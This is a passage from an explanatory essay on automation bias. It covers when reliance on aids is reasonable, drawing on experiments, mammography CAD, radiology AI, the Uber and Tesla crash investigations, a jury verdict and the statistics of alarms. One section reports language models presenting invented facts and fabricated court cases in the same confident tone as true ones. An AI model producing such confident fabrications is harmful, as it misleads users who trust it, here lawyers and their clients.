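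Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by showing people the conflicting evidence. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. They decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which gave different reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They generally went with the more reliable source, and on average had no preference for the computer. Two similar studies, about a car and a nuclear reactor, also found no average preference. This suggests that people who follow wrong instructions mostly haven't looked at the other evidence. But a driver approaching a flooded road isn't told how reliable each source is, and in the spacecraft simulation some participants called up every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

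In the car story, one source reported that the engine was overheating and the other reported no problem. People in a safe neighbourhood tended to stop the car, even when the warning came from the less reliable source. Skitka treats this as a bias towards action, but it may have been good sense, since stopping somewhere safe is a minor inconvenience compared with ruining the engine.

In another experiment, with 144 students, those whose training covered both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events. A second crew member and an on-screen reminder to verify had no effect on either kind of error.

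### When a good aid raises no alarm

When an aid that usually detects a problem raises no alarm, the problem becomes less likely. A Bayesian would therefore also miss some of the events that people miss when they have an aid.

Breast screening is a good test of this because the answer is rarely obvious. Specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas that may show cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the images of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases where the aid had failed. It had left nine of the cancers unmarked and marked only the wrong places in 11 more. Another 19 readers later saw the same cases without the aid.

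Readers without the aid recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers, and readers with it recalled 21%. The difference was smaller for wrongly marked cancers, at 66% without the aid and 53% with it. At least six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without those six, the difference for unmarked cancers is still large, at 54% and 33%. However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

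The readers who had the aid knew it from an earlier trial, in which it left about 1 in 13 cancers and 1 in 5 healthy cases unmarked. An image with no marks should therefore have cut a reader's estimate of the odds of cancer to about a third of what it was before. A reader who allows for this will want stronger evidence before reporting cancer, as people do when searching for rare targets, and so will miss more of the unmarked cancers.

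The last two rows of the table roughly estimate how many more, using the bell-curve model of signal detection. Both estimates assume the readers can tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as the unaided readers could.

| Reader | Unmarked cancers recalled | Unmarked healthy cases recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 46% | 12% |
| With the aid | 21% | 6% |
| Ideal reader who allows for the missing marks | 18% | 2% |
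| Reader who only becomes stricter, until recalling 6% of healthy cases | 32% | 6% |

The fall from 46% to 21% is no larger than an ideal reader's would have been, so it doesn't by itself show that the readers trusted the aid too much. But an ideal reader would have recalled hardly any of the healthy women, fewer than these readers did. If the aid had only made readers stricter about whom to recall, they should still have found about 32% of the unmarked cancers. The 11-point shortfall suggests that some readers also searched the unmarked images less thoroughly, unless the two groups differed in skill.

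Alberdi and colleagues acknowledged that treating an absence of marks as reassurance might be rational. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) develops the idea and distinguishes searching less from demanding stronger evidence. Users can do either because they have correctly learned what the aid's output is worth, which the paper calls "normative reliance". Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that training users to trust the aid less would solve the problem. An aid can also cause errors among people who don't trust it at all, for example by producing so many false marks that readers run out of time.

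An aid can improve decisions on average and still harm some patients. If it helps readers find more common cancers but causes them to miss more of a rare kind, some patients are safer while others are at greater risk. Because the test set contained an unusual number of failures, it could reveal this danger but not whether the aid was harmful overall. In the earlier trial, the aid had made no significant difference to the readers' average performance.

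### Too little weight as well as too much

Cases chosen because the aid failed on them are well suited to detecting too much reliance, but can hardly reveal too little. To detect too little reliance, researchers need ordinary cases and a calculation of what a Bayesian would have concluded from each. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz made this comparison in a 2023 study of radiologists with AI assistance, described in *Against human-AI collaboration* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions less weight, relative to their own information, than a Bayesian would have, which is the opposite of automation bias.

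They also failed to allow for the correlation between the AI's predictions and what they could see. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as likely with the disease as without it, which brings the odds to even. The AI then reports the disease, and its reports are also nine times as likely when the disease is present. If the AI is responding to independent evidence, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If it is only responding to the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and the chance is still 50%. The hourly plot on the Royal Majesty was an extreme case of this, since it agreed with the GPS only because it was copied from it.

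When the AI and the radiologist agree, these two mistakes partly cancel out, because one leads the radiologist to give the AI too little weight and the other to be too impressed by the agreement. When the AI and the radiologist disagree, giving the AI too little weight leads the radiologist to reject too much good advice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless somebody can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

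People who accept advice about as often as they should may still accept the wrong advice. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, by Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, describes a framework from Guo and colleagues (2024) that separates two sources of loss. One is relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the other is misjudging whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right in a particular case.

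In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80. An ideal decision maker uses clues in each case to decide whether to follow the AI, follows it on 80 questions and gets 90 right. Someone who always follows the AI gets 80 right, ten fewer than the ideal, because they rely on it too much. Someone who follows it on 80 questions picked at random gets only 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68. This last person relies on the AI as often as the ideal decision maker does, so advice to trust it more cautiously would not address their problem, which is that they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Until they can, they would do better to follow the AI every time.

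The example also counts against a common rule of thumb that people should follow an AI with 80% accuracy about 80% of the time. Mikhaylova and colleagues criticise this rule and suggest asking users for their own probability estimate before showing them the AI's answer, then calculating how the two combine. This could help a user who forgets to use relevant knowledge, but not one who has none.

### Advice from language models

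Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give the user little evidence of an error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that these models can present invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones. If a confident tone is equally common in right and wrong answers, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The reader has to look for evidence elsewhere, unlike a driver who can see water across the road.

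In one of their examples, lawyers submitted a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented. An invented case can look much like a real one, so the lawyers may have seen nothing suspicious. But they could have looked up each case in a few minutes, and a false citation can seriously harm a client and a career. Their mistake was skipping a quick check when the stakes were high, which is different from ignoring visible evidence such as a flood.

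Ibrahim and colleagues also used language models to sort 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of the incidents from 2015 to 2025. As with the GPS stories, nobody knows how many uses went well, so this share doesn't measure how often people rely too much on AI. They define overreliance as reliance without "adequate" verification, but don't say how much verification is adequate.

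Attempts to help people judge AI advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025. They classed the intervention's effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven experiments, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, who may not have known enough to recognise bad advice whatever help they got. The results therefore give little indication of how an experienced lawyer or doctor would do.

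### Why an accepted error is not always overreliance

Many of these studies define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis use that definition, and Mikhaylova and colleagues report that researchers most often measure overreliance by counting the wrong suggestions people accept. Ibrahim and colleagues also include delegating a decision when that is undesirable, even if the result is right.

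Counting accepted errors means judging people by the outcome. A driver might never look for errors but respond perfectly to water across the road. Of the 1,000 wrong instructions in the earlier example, 500 lead to water, and the driver turns back each time. The driver follows the other 500, where there is no water. On a dry road, the chance that an instruction is wrong is only about 1 in 20,000, so following it is usually the right decision. Yet this driver has accepted half of the wrong instructions and would score 50% for overreliance. The driver has also turned back from about 100 correct instructions, which would count as underreliance.

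The driver could score zero only by checking every instruction another way or never using the navigator. The score also depends on things the driver can't control. If water accompanied 90% of wrong instructions, the same driver would score 10%.

A count of errors is more informative when the experimenter knows what evidence each person had. Skitka's students could see gauges that were always right, so each wrong instruction they followed shows at least that they didn't use the best evidence on the screen. In Alberdi's study, a reader who missed an unmarked cancer might have overlooked something visible, or there might have been nothing to see. It would be fairer to compare each decision with the best one possible on the evidence the person had, and to judge separately whether more evidence was worth the effort of finding it. By that measure, a driver who follows a wrong GPS instruction on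 a dry, ordinary road has usually made no mistake, but driving into a flood is a serious mistake even if the car gets through.

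## What do accidents and observed driving show?

Accident reports, like counts of accepted errors, cover only failures that the driver did not catch. But a thorough investigation establishes what the driver could see, which warnings sounded and how they behaved on earlier trips. Investigators recovered such evidence after two crashes five days apart in March 2018.

### A test car in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. The cars did all the driving on mapped routes, while an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

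The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash but one lap earlier. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

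The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the collision. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

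Nineteen minutes earlier, the operator had responded quickly to a failure that came with an alert, taking control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. When the system failed to recognise the pedestrian, it gave no alert until it was too late, so she could have caught the failure only by watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

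The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun putting one employee in each car instead of two. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the videos. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award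 for the last quarter of 2017.

### A commuter in Mountain View

On 23 March, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in California in a Tesla Model X, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system controlling the steering and speed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered the car into a paved triangle not meant for traffic, between its lane and an exit lane that split off to the left. The car then accelerated from about 63 to 71 mph, towards the cruising speed the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died in hospital.

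A game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use matched online play. The driver did not brake or steer in the last few seconds before the crash. Earlier in the trip, the car had given two visual alerts and one audible alert because it detected no hands on the wheel. It gave no alerts in the last 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. Tesla's software at the time allowed up to three minutes without hands on that kind of road before the first alert. The collision warning did not sound either, because Tesla had not designed it to detect roadside barriers.

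This driver also knew about the problem. The car's logs show that Autopilot had steered left on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place, and that he had corrected it within two seconds both times. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

The NTSB put the machine and the driver together in its statement of probable cause. Autopilot had steered into the triangle, and the driver had not responded because of distraction, probably by the game, and "overreliance". The contributing cause was Tesla's ineffective way of monitoring the driver's attention. In the Tempe case, by contrast, the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian is not in the probable cause at all. One reason may be that Uber's system was still in development, and the NTSB expected such a system to fail and the operator to be ready for it. (Tesla also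 described Autopilot as a "beta", but sold it to the public.)

The driver's death also depended on a damaged crash cushion, which he could not have been expected to consider. The cushion, in front of the barrier, should have absorbed much of the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not replaced it. That car's driver had hit it at more than 75 mph and survived. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working.

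### What the drivers could have known beforehand

It is fairest to judge these two people by applying the checking rule to the evidence from before each crash. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's whole fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A lap took roughly 23.5 minutes, so the fleet had spent about 20,000 hours on it. By the rule of three, 20,000 hours without a fatal failure would rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,500 hours. Continuous watching at $18 an hour is worth its cost if it prevents one death in 556,000 hours, so even the fleet's entire record could not have justified looking away. That record also made the software seem safer than it was, because somebody had usually been watching. Uber was also paying the operator to watch during the time she spent on the show.

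The Mountain View driver had better evidence and a clearer reason to watch the road. The NTSB examined 15 days of logs and found the two earlier errors, which is at least one for every eight mornings. Watching the road for 30 seconds around that exit would have cost him 15 cents' worth of time, and was worth doing if it prevented a death on more than one trip in 67 million. The game had been active on his phone during each of that week's commutes, including the one on 19 March, so he may have wrongly concluded from catching the earlier errors that he could play and still correct the steering in time.

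Neither judgement depends on the fact that somebody died. The operator's 26.5-second look away from the road on the first lap was as careless as the one before the crash, though it caused no harm.

### A jury's answer

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but a federal jury in Miami did for another Autopilot crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside (Claims Journal, 2026). Benavides died, and Angulo survived.

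Tesla usually blames the driver in such cases, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That defence worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver, McGee, admitted that he had not been driving safely. But Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that his admission did not necessarily make him solely to blame, especially since he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, adds that Bloom let a failure-to-warn claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

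In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. CBT News reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the award. The judge refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's decision.

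Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

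The jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share of the blame, so it evidently did not think his trust in Autopilot was reasonable. It could consistently hold Tesla partly responsible too, because a company can be liable for failing to prevent a mistake it could have foreseen. The checking rule leads to a similar conclusion about McGee. Stopping to pick up the phone might have taken two minutes of his time, worth 60 cents, and was worthwhile if it would prevent more than one death in about 17 million such cases. Tesla also argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed. If so, he was counting on the car to brake in a situation where it would not.

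But a court decides who should pay for a particular loss, and it doesn't hear cases in which a driver retrieved a phone safely. The percentages divide responsibility for one crash and don't measure how much trust in Autopilot would have been justified.

### The trips that nobody investigates

These drivers all did something hard to defend, but their crashes don't show that people who rely on driver assistance usually behave like them or look away too much. Crashes are bound to involve inattentive drivers, even if inattention is rare.

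The NTSB had investigated four crashes with Autopilot active by early 2020 and found an inattentive driver in each. Those findings help explain how the crashes happened, but they show little about how often other owners looked away, because even drivers who rarely look away can have most of their crashes when they do. Suppose drivers look away 5% of the time, and catch 99% of the system's dangerous errors when they are watching and 10% when they are not. Out of 100,000 errors, 95,000 happen while the driver is watching and cause 950 crashes. The other 5,000 errors cause 4,500 crashes. An investigator would find an inattentive driver in 83% of the crashes. If drivers looked away only 1% of the time, the share would still be 48%.

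To learn how dangerous a behaviour is, researchers need to know how common it is on trips that end safely, which crash reports don't show. In 2016, Dingus and colleagues studied phone use in recordings of more than 3,000 people's everyday driving. They found that handling a phone was more common just before crashes than in ordinary driving, and estimated that it multiplied the risk of a crash by 3.6.

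The barrier in Mountain View is another example of what a list of crashes leaves out. Other vehicles had hit it at least five times in the previous three years, once fatally. About 245,000 vehicles a day used that part of the highway, so if half were going south, roughly 134 million passed the barrier in three years, or 27 million for every strike. On a list of collisions, the Tesla is just one more vehicle. The logs of its uneventful mornings are what reveal that it had turned towards the barrier twice in 15 days or fewer. (Nobody counted the human drivers who drifted towards the barrier and recovered, so the two rates measure different things.)

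### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight makes it even harder to judge a driver fairly. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Those not told the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34%. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won. Fischhoff asked them how likely each outcome had been before the result, and they gave a British victory an average chance of 57%.

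In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants to consider whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case of a flood. The instructions set a break-even point, as the checking rule does. The watchman was worth the money if the chance of a flood was more than 10%. Before any flood, 24% of participants thought the city should hire him. Among those told instead that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to. Warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

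Experts also judge the same behaviour more harshly after a bad result. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 medical cases, and changed the severity of the patient's injury for some reviewers. The share who called identical care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

An investigator can reduce this problem by relying on evidence from before the accident. The Tempe operators had trained for jaywalking pedestrians and told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely, and the Mountain View driver's text message dated from four days before the crash. By contrast, nobody had written down a worry about a loose cable before the Royal Majesty sailed, though it is easy to say now that an officer should have suspected one.

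### Is complacency an explanation?

The Tempe report also illustrates the complaint that Dekker and Hollnagel made in 2004. The NTSB concluded that the operator's long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". The report defines automation complacency as a drop in performance that results from "less-than-adequate monitoring". The explanation is therefore circular, because it attributes the operator's failure to monitor the car to inadequate monitoring.

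Dekker and Hollnagel think a real explanation breaks a phenomenon down into parts that researchers can observe. Overconfidence and self-satisfaction don't explain complacency in this way, because they need explaining just as much. And if an investigator infers complacency from a missed failure, every missed failure will count as evidence of complacency.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure each of the three concepts in the title through behaviour, bodily signals or questionnaires, separately from how well the person performs the task. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you. The same defence works for complacency in the laboratory. Researchers who track people's eyes before an automated aid fails could have found that people with a reliable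 aid check as often as everyone else. That result would have contradicted the theory, so the theory is testable.

The reply helps much less with accident reports. In Tempe, a camera gave the NTSB an independent measure of where the operator looked, and she looked down for 34% of the time. Calling this "complacency" adds nothing to the description of what she did, but it does add the claim that she looked away because the car had been so reliable, and would have looked away less in a worse car or if she had been driving. Investigators did not test that claim. Her show was already streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so nothing about the car's performance that evening prompted her to start it. She may have learned from 73 earlier runs that little would happen, or been bored, or watched shows in ordinary cars too. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to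 observe the same people with and without automation, on days when nothing goes wrong.

### Ordinary drivers on camera

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) observed 20 volunteers driving in Massachusetts for a month, as Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*. Ten people drove a car with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and ten drove a Volvo that could also keep itself in the lane. Cameras recorded when they handled a phone, turned to another device or took both hands off the wheel. At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with and without the lane-centring system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start.

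The drivers were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a driver who lets go of the wheel in manual driving soon leaves the lane. The change over four weeks is more informative, though its size is very uncertain because there were only ten drivers. Some of it may reflect drivers getting used to the cameras.

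Dunn, Dingus and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in *Investigating the impact of driving automation systems on distracted driving behaviors*. Owners who already knew their cars' driver assistance were nearly twice as likely to do something distracting when it was on as when it was off. People who had borrowed similar cars for a few weeks were, if anything, less distracted with it on. Part of this contrast may reflect who was in each group, since people who buy driver assistance may be keener to do other things while driving. But together with the Volvo study, it suggests that people watch an unfamiliar system closely at first and relax as it keeps working.

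Such a change could be reasonable if new users start out too cautious, but they learn almost nothing about rare, dangerous failures from a month of driving. Someone who covers 1,000 miles with the system on and sees no dangerous error can only rule out error rates above about one in 330 miles. By the earlier estimate, continuous watching is worthwhile until fatal failures are rarer than about one in 17 million miles. The drivers had learned a lot about how the car handles a normal commute, and they seem to have applied that knowledge to failures they had never seen.

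*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT, 2021) compared where Tesla owners looked just before and just after 290 occasions when they took over from Autopilot. With Autopilot on, 22% of their glances down or towards the central screen lasted longer than two seconds, compared with 4% after they took over. The two periods were only moments apart, so differences between roads can't explain much of the gap. But the drivers chose when to take over, and probably did so when they expected to need their eyes on the road.

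Fridman and colleagues were more optimistic in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They studied 21 Teslas whose drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles, and examined 18,928 occasions when it was switched off. They concluded that the drivers had stayed watchful enough to supervise it, because they kept taking over in tricky situations. This sample is biased in the opposite direction from accident reports. It leaves out most of the errors that drivers missed, because a driver who takes over has usually noticed the problem. A sample of 21 cars is also too small to expect even one fatal error.

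Glances are an imperfect measure too, since people can watch the road without being ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people on a test track supervise a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking straight at it. Some had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

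### Do people look away when the road is easier?

If drivers adapt sensibly, they should look away more on a straight, quiet road than on a difficult one. In *Driving context influences drivers' decision to engage in visual–manual phone tasks*, Emma Tivesten and Marco Dozza (2015) looked for this pattern in manual driving. They watched video of 1,432 trips and found 374 occasions when a driver dialled, texted or read on a phone. Drivers were more likely to start these tasks when the car was standing still and less likely at high speed or with a passenger. Drivers also waited until after sharp turns and lane changes.

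So drivers took the difficulty of the road into account, as far as they could foresee it. But they were just as likely to pick up the phone with a car ahead as without one, and they did not slow down to give themselves more time. Tivesten and Dozza warned that this might leave too little margin if the car in front suddenly braked.

In *Multitasking While Driving*, Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang (2023) analysed 31,378 episodes of touchscreen use on real roads and found the same kind of adaptation with driver assistance. Drivers adjusted their glances to their speed and to the curve of the road, but the automation made a bigger difference than either. When the car was steering and controlling its speed, the average glance at the screen was 36% longer than in manual driving, and drivers touched the screen 17% more often in each episode. The road data that Jokinen and colleagues used show a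 similar pattern.

These findings suggest that drivers still respond to road conditions when the car steers itself, since they look up more on fast or winding roads. But speed and bends mostly indicate how hard a road is for a person, and the automation may fail elsewhere. The road in Mountain View was easy for a human driver in clear weather, but the faded lines of an exit lane misled Autopilot. Drivers who look away on easy roads will therefore look away in some of the places where it is most important to watch the system. A better test of whether drivers adapt sensibly would compare the same drivers' glances in places where their system often makes mistakes, such as exits and roadworks, with their glances on equally easy stretches where it rarely does.

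## How should alerts work when failures are rare?

Drivers could safely look away more often if an alert warned them whenever the car was about to make a mistake. Machines, unlike people, also don't get worse at watching for rare signals as the hours pass. But the rarer a failure is, the harder it is to build an alert for it that people have good reason to believe.

Suppose a fault is present in one minute out of every 10,000. A detector sounds an alarm in 99% of the minutes with a fault and 1% of the minutes without one. Out of a million minutes, 100 have a fault, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 minutes. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

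In general, if *p* is the base rate of the fault, *h* the detector's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value is

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Half of the alarms are real when (1 − *p*) × *f* equals *p* × *h*, which here requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. A better hit rate hardly helps, since even a perfect one would add only one real alarm per million minutes. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the detector require stronger evidence, but then it misses more faults. In the bell-curve model of signal detection, the same detector would catch only 81% of faults if it were set strictly enough for half of its alarms to be real.

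Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false warnings, which drivers dislike. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system. It gave about one warning per 100 miles, and nearly half were false. At that rate, drivers would get 10,000 warnings per million miles but have only a few crashes, so most of the other warnings must have been for situations the driver would have survived anyway.

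An alarm that is nearly always false can still be worth checking. In the example, the alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If a reliable check takes ten seconds, and that time is worth 5 cents, checking is worthwhile when catching a real fault would prevent a loss of more than about $5. If an airline crew instead breaks off an approach without checking, at a cost of $2,000, that is worthwhile only when it would prevent a loss of more than about $200,000 if the fault is real.

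### Crying wolf

People who get many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings during a tracking task, with money to win or lose on both. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were real and mostly slowly when few were. The change came when the share of real warnings fell from 39% to 25%, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the experiment's costs and benefits, although an investigator who saw only the slow responses might have called them complacent.

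Other people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are real, which is harder to defend. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students followed this pattern, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

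Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a real alarm from a false one. Suppose a quarter of the alarms are real, and missing a real alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random is right only 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%, of the time. If a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response, it is best to answer every alarm. Outside the laboratory, though, a person who answers a few alarms can notice if more of them start to be real.

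Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. They could not check whether an alarm was right. Each correct decision about a container earned two points, and each wrong one lost two. The share of real alarms varied between groups from 10% to 90%. In the groups where at most half the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

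When fewer than half of the alarms were real, participants could earn the most points by ignoring them all, which also left more time for the sums. Manzey and colleagues therefore call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety". The scoring treated a missed fault and a needless repair as equally bad, but few chemical plant operators would. The experiment shows that people can respond sensibly to their incentives and still behave in a way that would be dangerous if the stakes were different.

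### Can false alarms make people distrust silence?

An alarm system also gives information when it is silent. Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people may trust alarms and silence separately. He called responding to an alarm "compliance" and taking no precautions during silence "reliance". Most discussions of automation use "reliance" more broadly. In principle, a person's response to an alarm should depend on how often alarms are real, and their trust in silence should depend on how often there is a fault when the system is silent.

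False alarms therefore give people little reason to distrust a detector's silence, and may even be a reason to trust it more. The detector in the opening example misses one fault per million minutes. At the stricter setting, its alarms would be far more believable, but it would miss 19 faults in the same time, so its silence would be much less reassuring.

People don't always judge an aid's alarms and its silence separately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley with aids that were right 60% of the time. Misses reduced only people's trust in the aid's silence, but false alarms reduced both their response to alarms and their trust in silence. People whose aid gave false alarms even did worse at a separate tracking task than people who had no aid.

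Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. A red or green cue predicted whether it was there. In two of the four groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, while the red cue was right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. The group with the less accurate red cue showed no sign of trusting the green one. In the other two groups, only the green cue's accuracy varied, and this did not affect how people responded to the red cue.

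A common explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses because a miss is silent, doesn't fit this experiment well. Both cues were visible, and the students learned after every image whether they had been right. People may instead fear missing something, so any doubt about the system makes them distrust its reassurance. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found some support for this. They let 72 students look at an image again for a small fee. Students whose aid gave many false alarms looked again often when told the task was cancer screening, whatever the aid had indicated, and much less when told it was sorting tissue. But the results did not fully match the predictions, and Wiczorek and Meyer advise caution.

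Other experiments have found no such spillover. In the chemical plant experiment, the groups whose alarms were real 10%, 30% and 50% of the time all trusted silence almost completely. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that people did better with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each, and concluded that designers have some justification for accepting more false alarms.

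The evidence clearly shows that false alarms weaken responses to alarms, but it is mixed on whether they also weaken people's trust that no alarm means no fault. The studies also used tasks where faults were common. In the experiment with the digits, a green cue was wrong at least 1 time in 20, whereas silence from the detector in the opening example is wrong about once in a million. Drivers who have had hundreds of false warnings may be annoyed with the system, but they have had almost no chance to learn whether they can rely on its silence.

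### Letting people check the alarm

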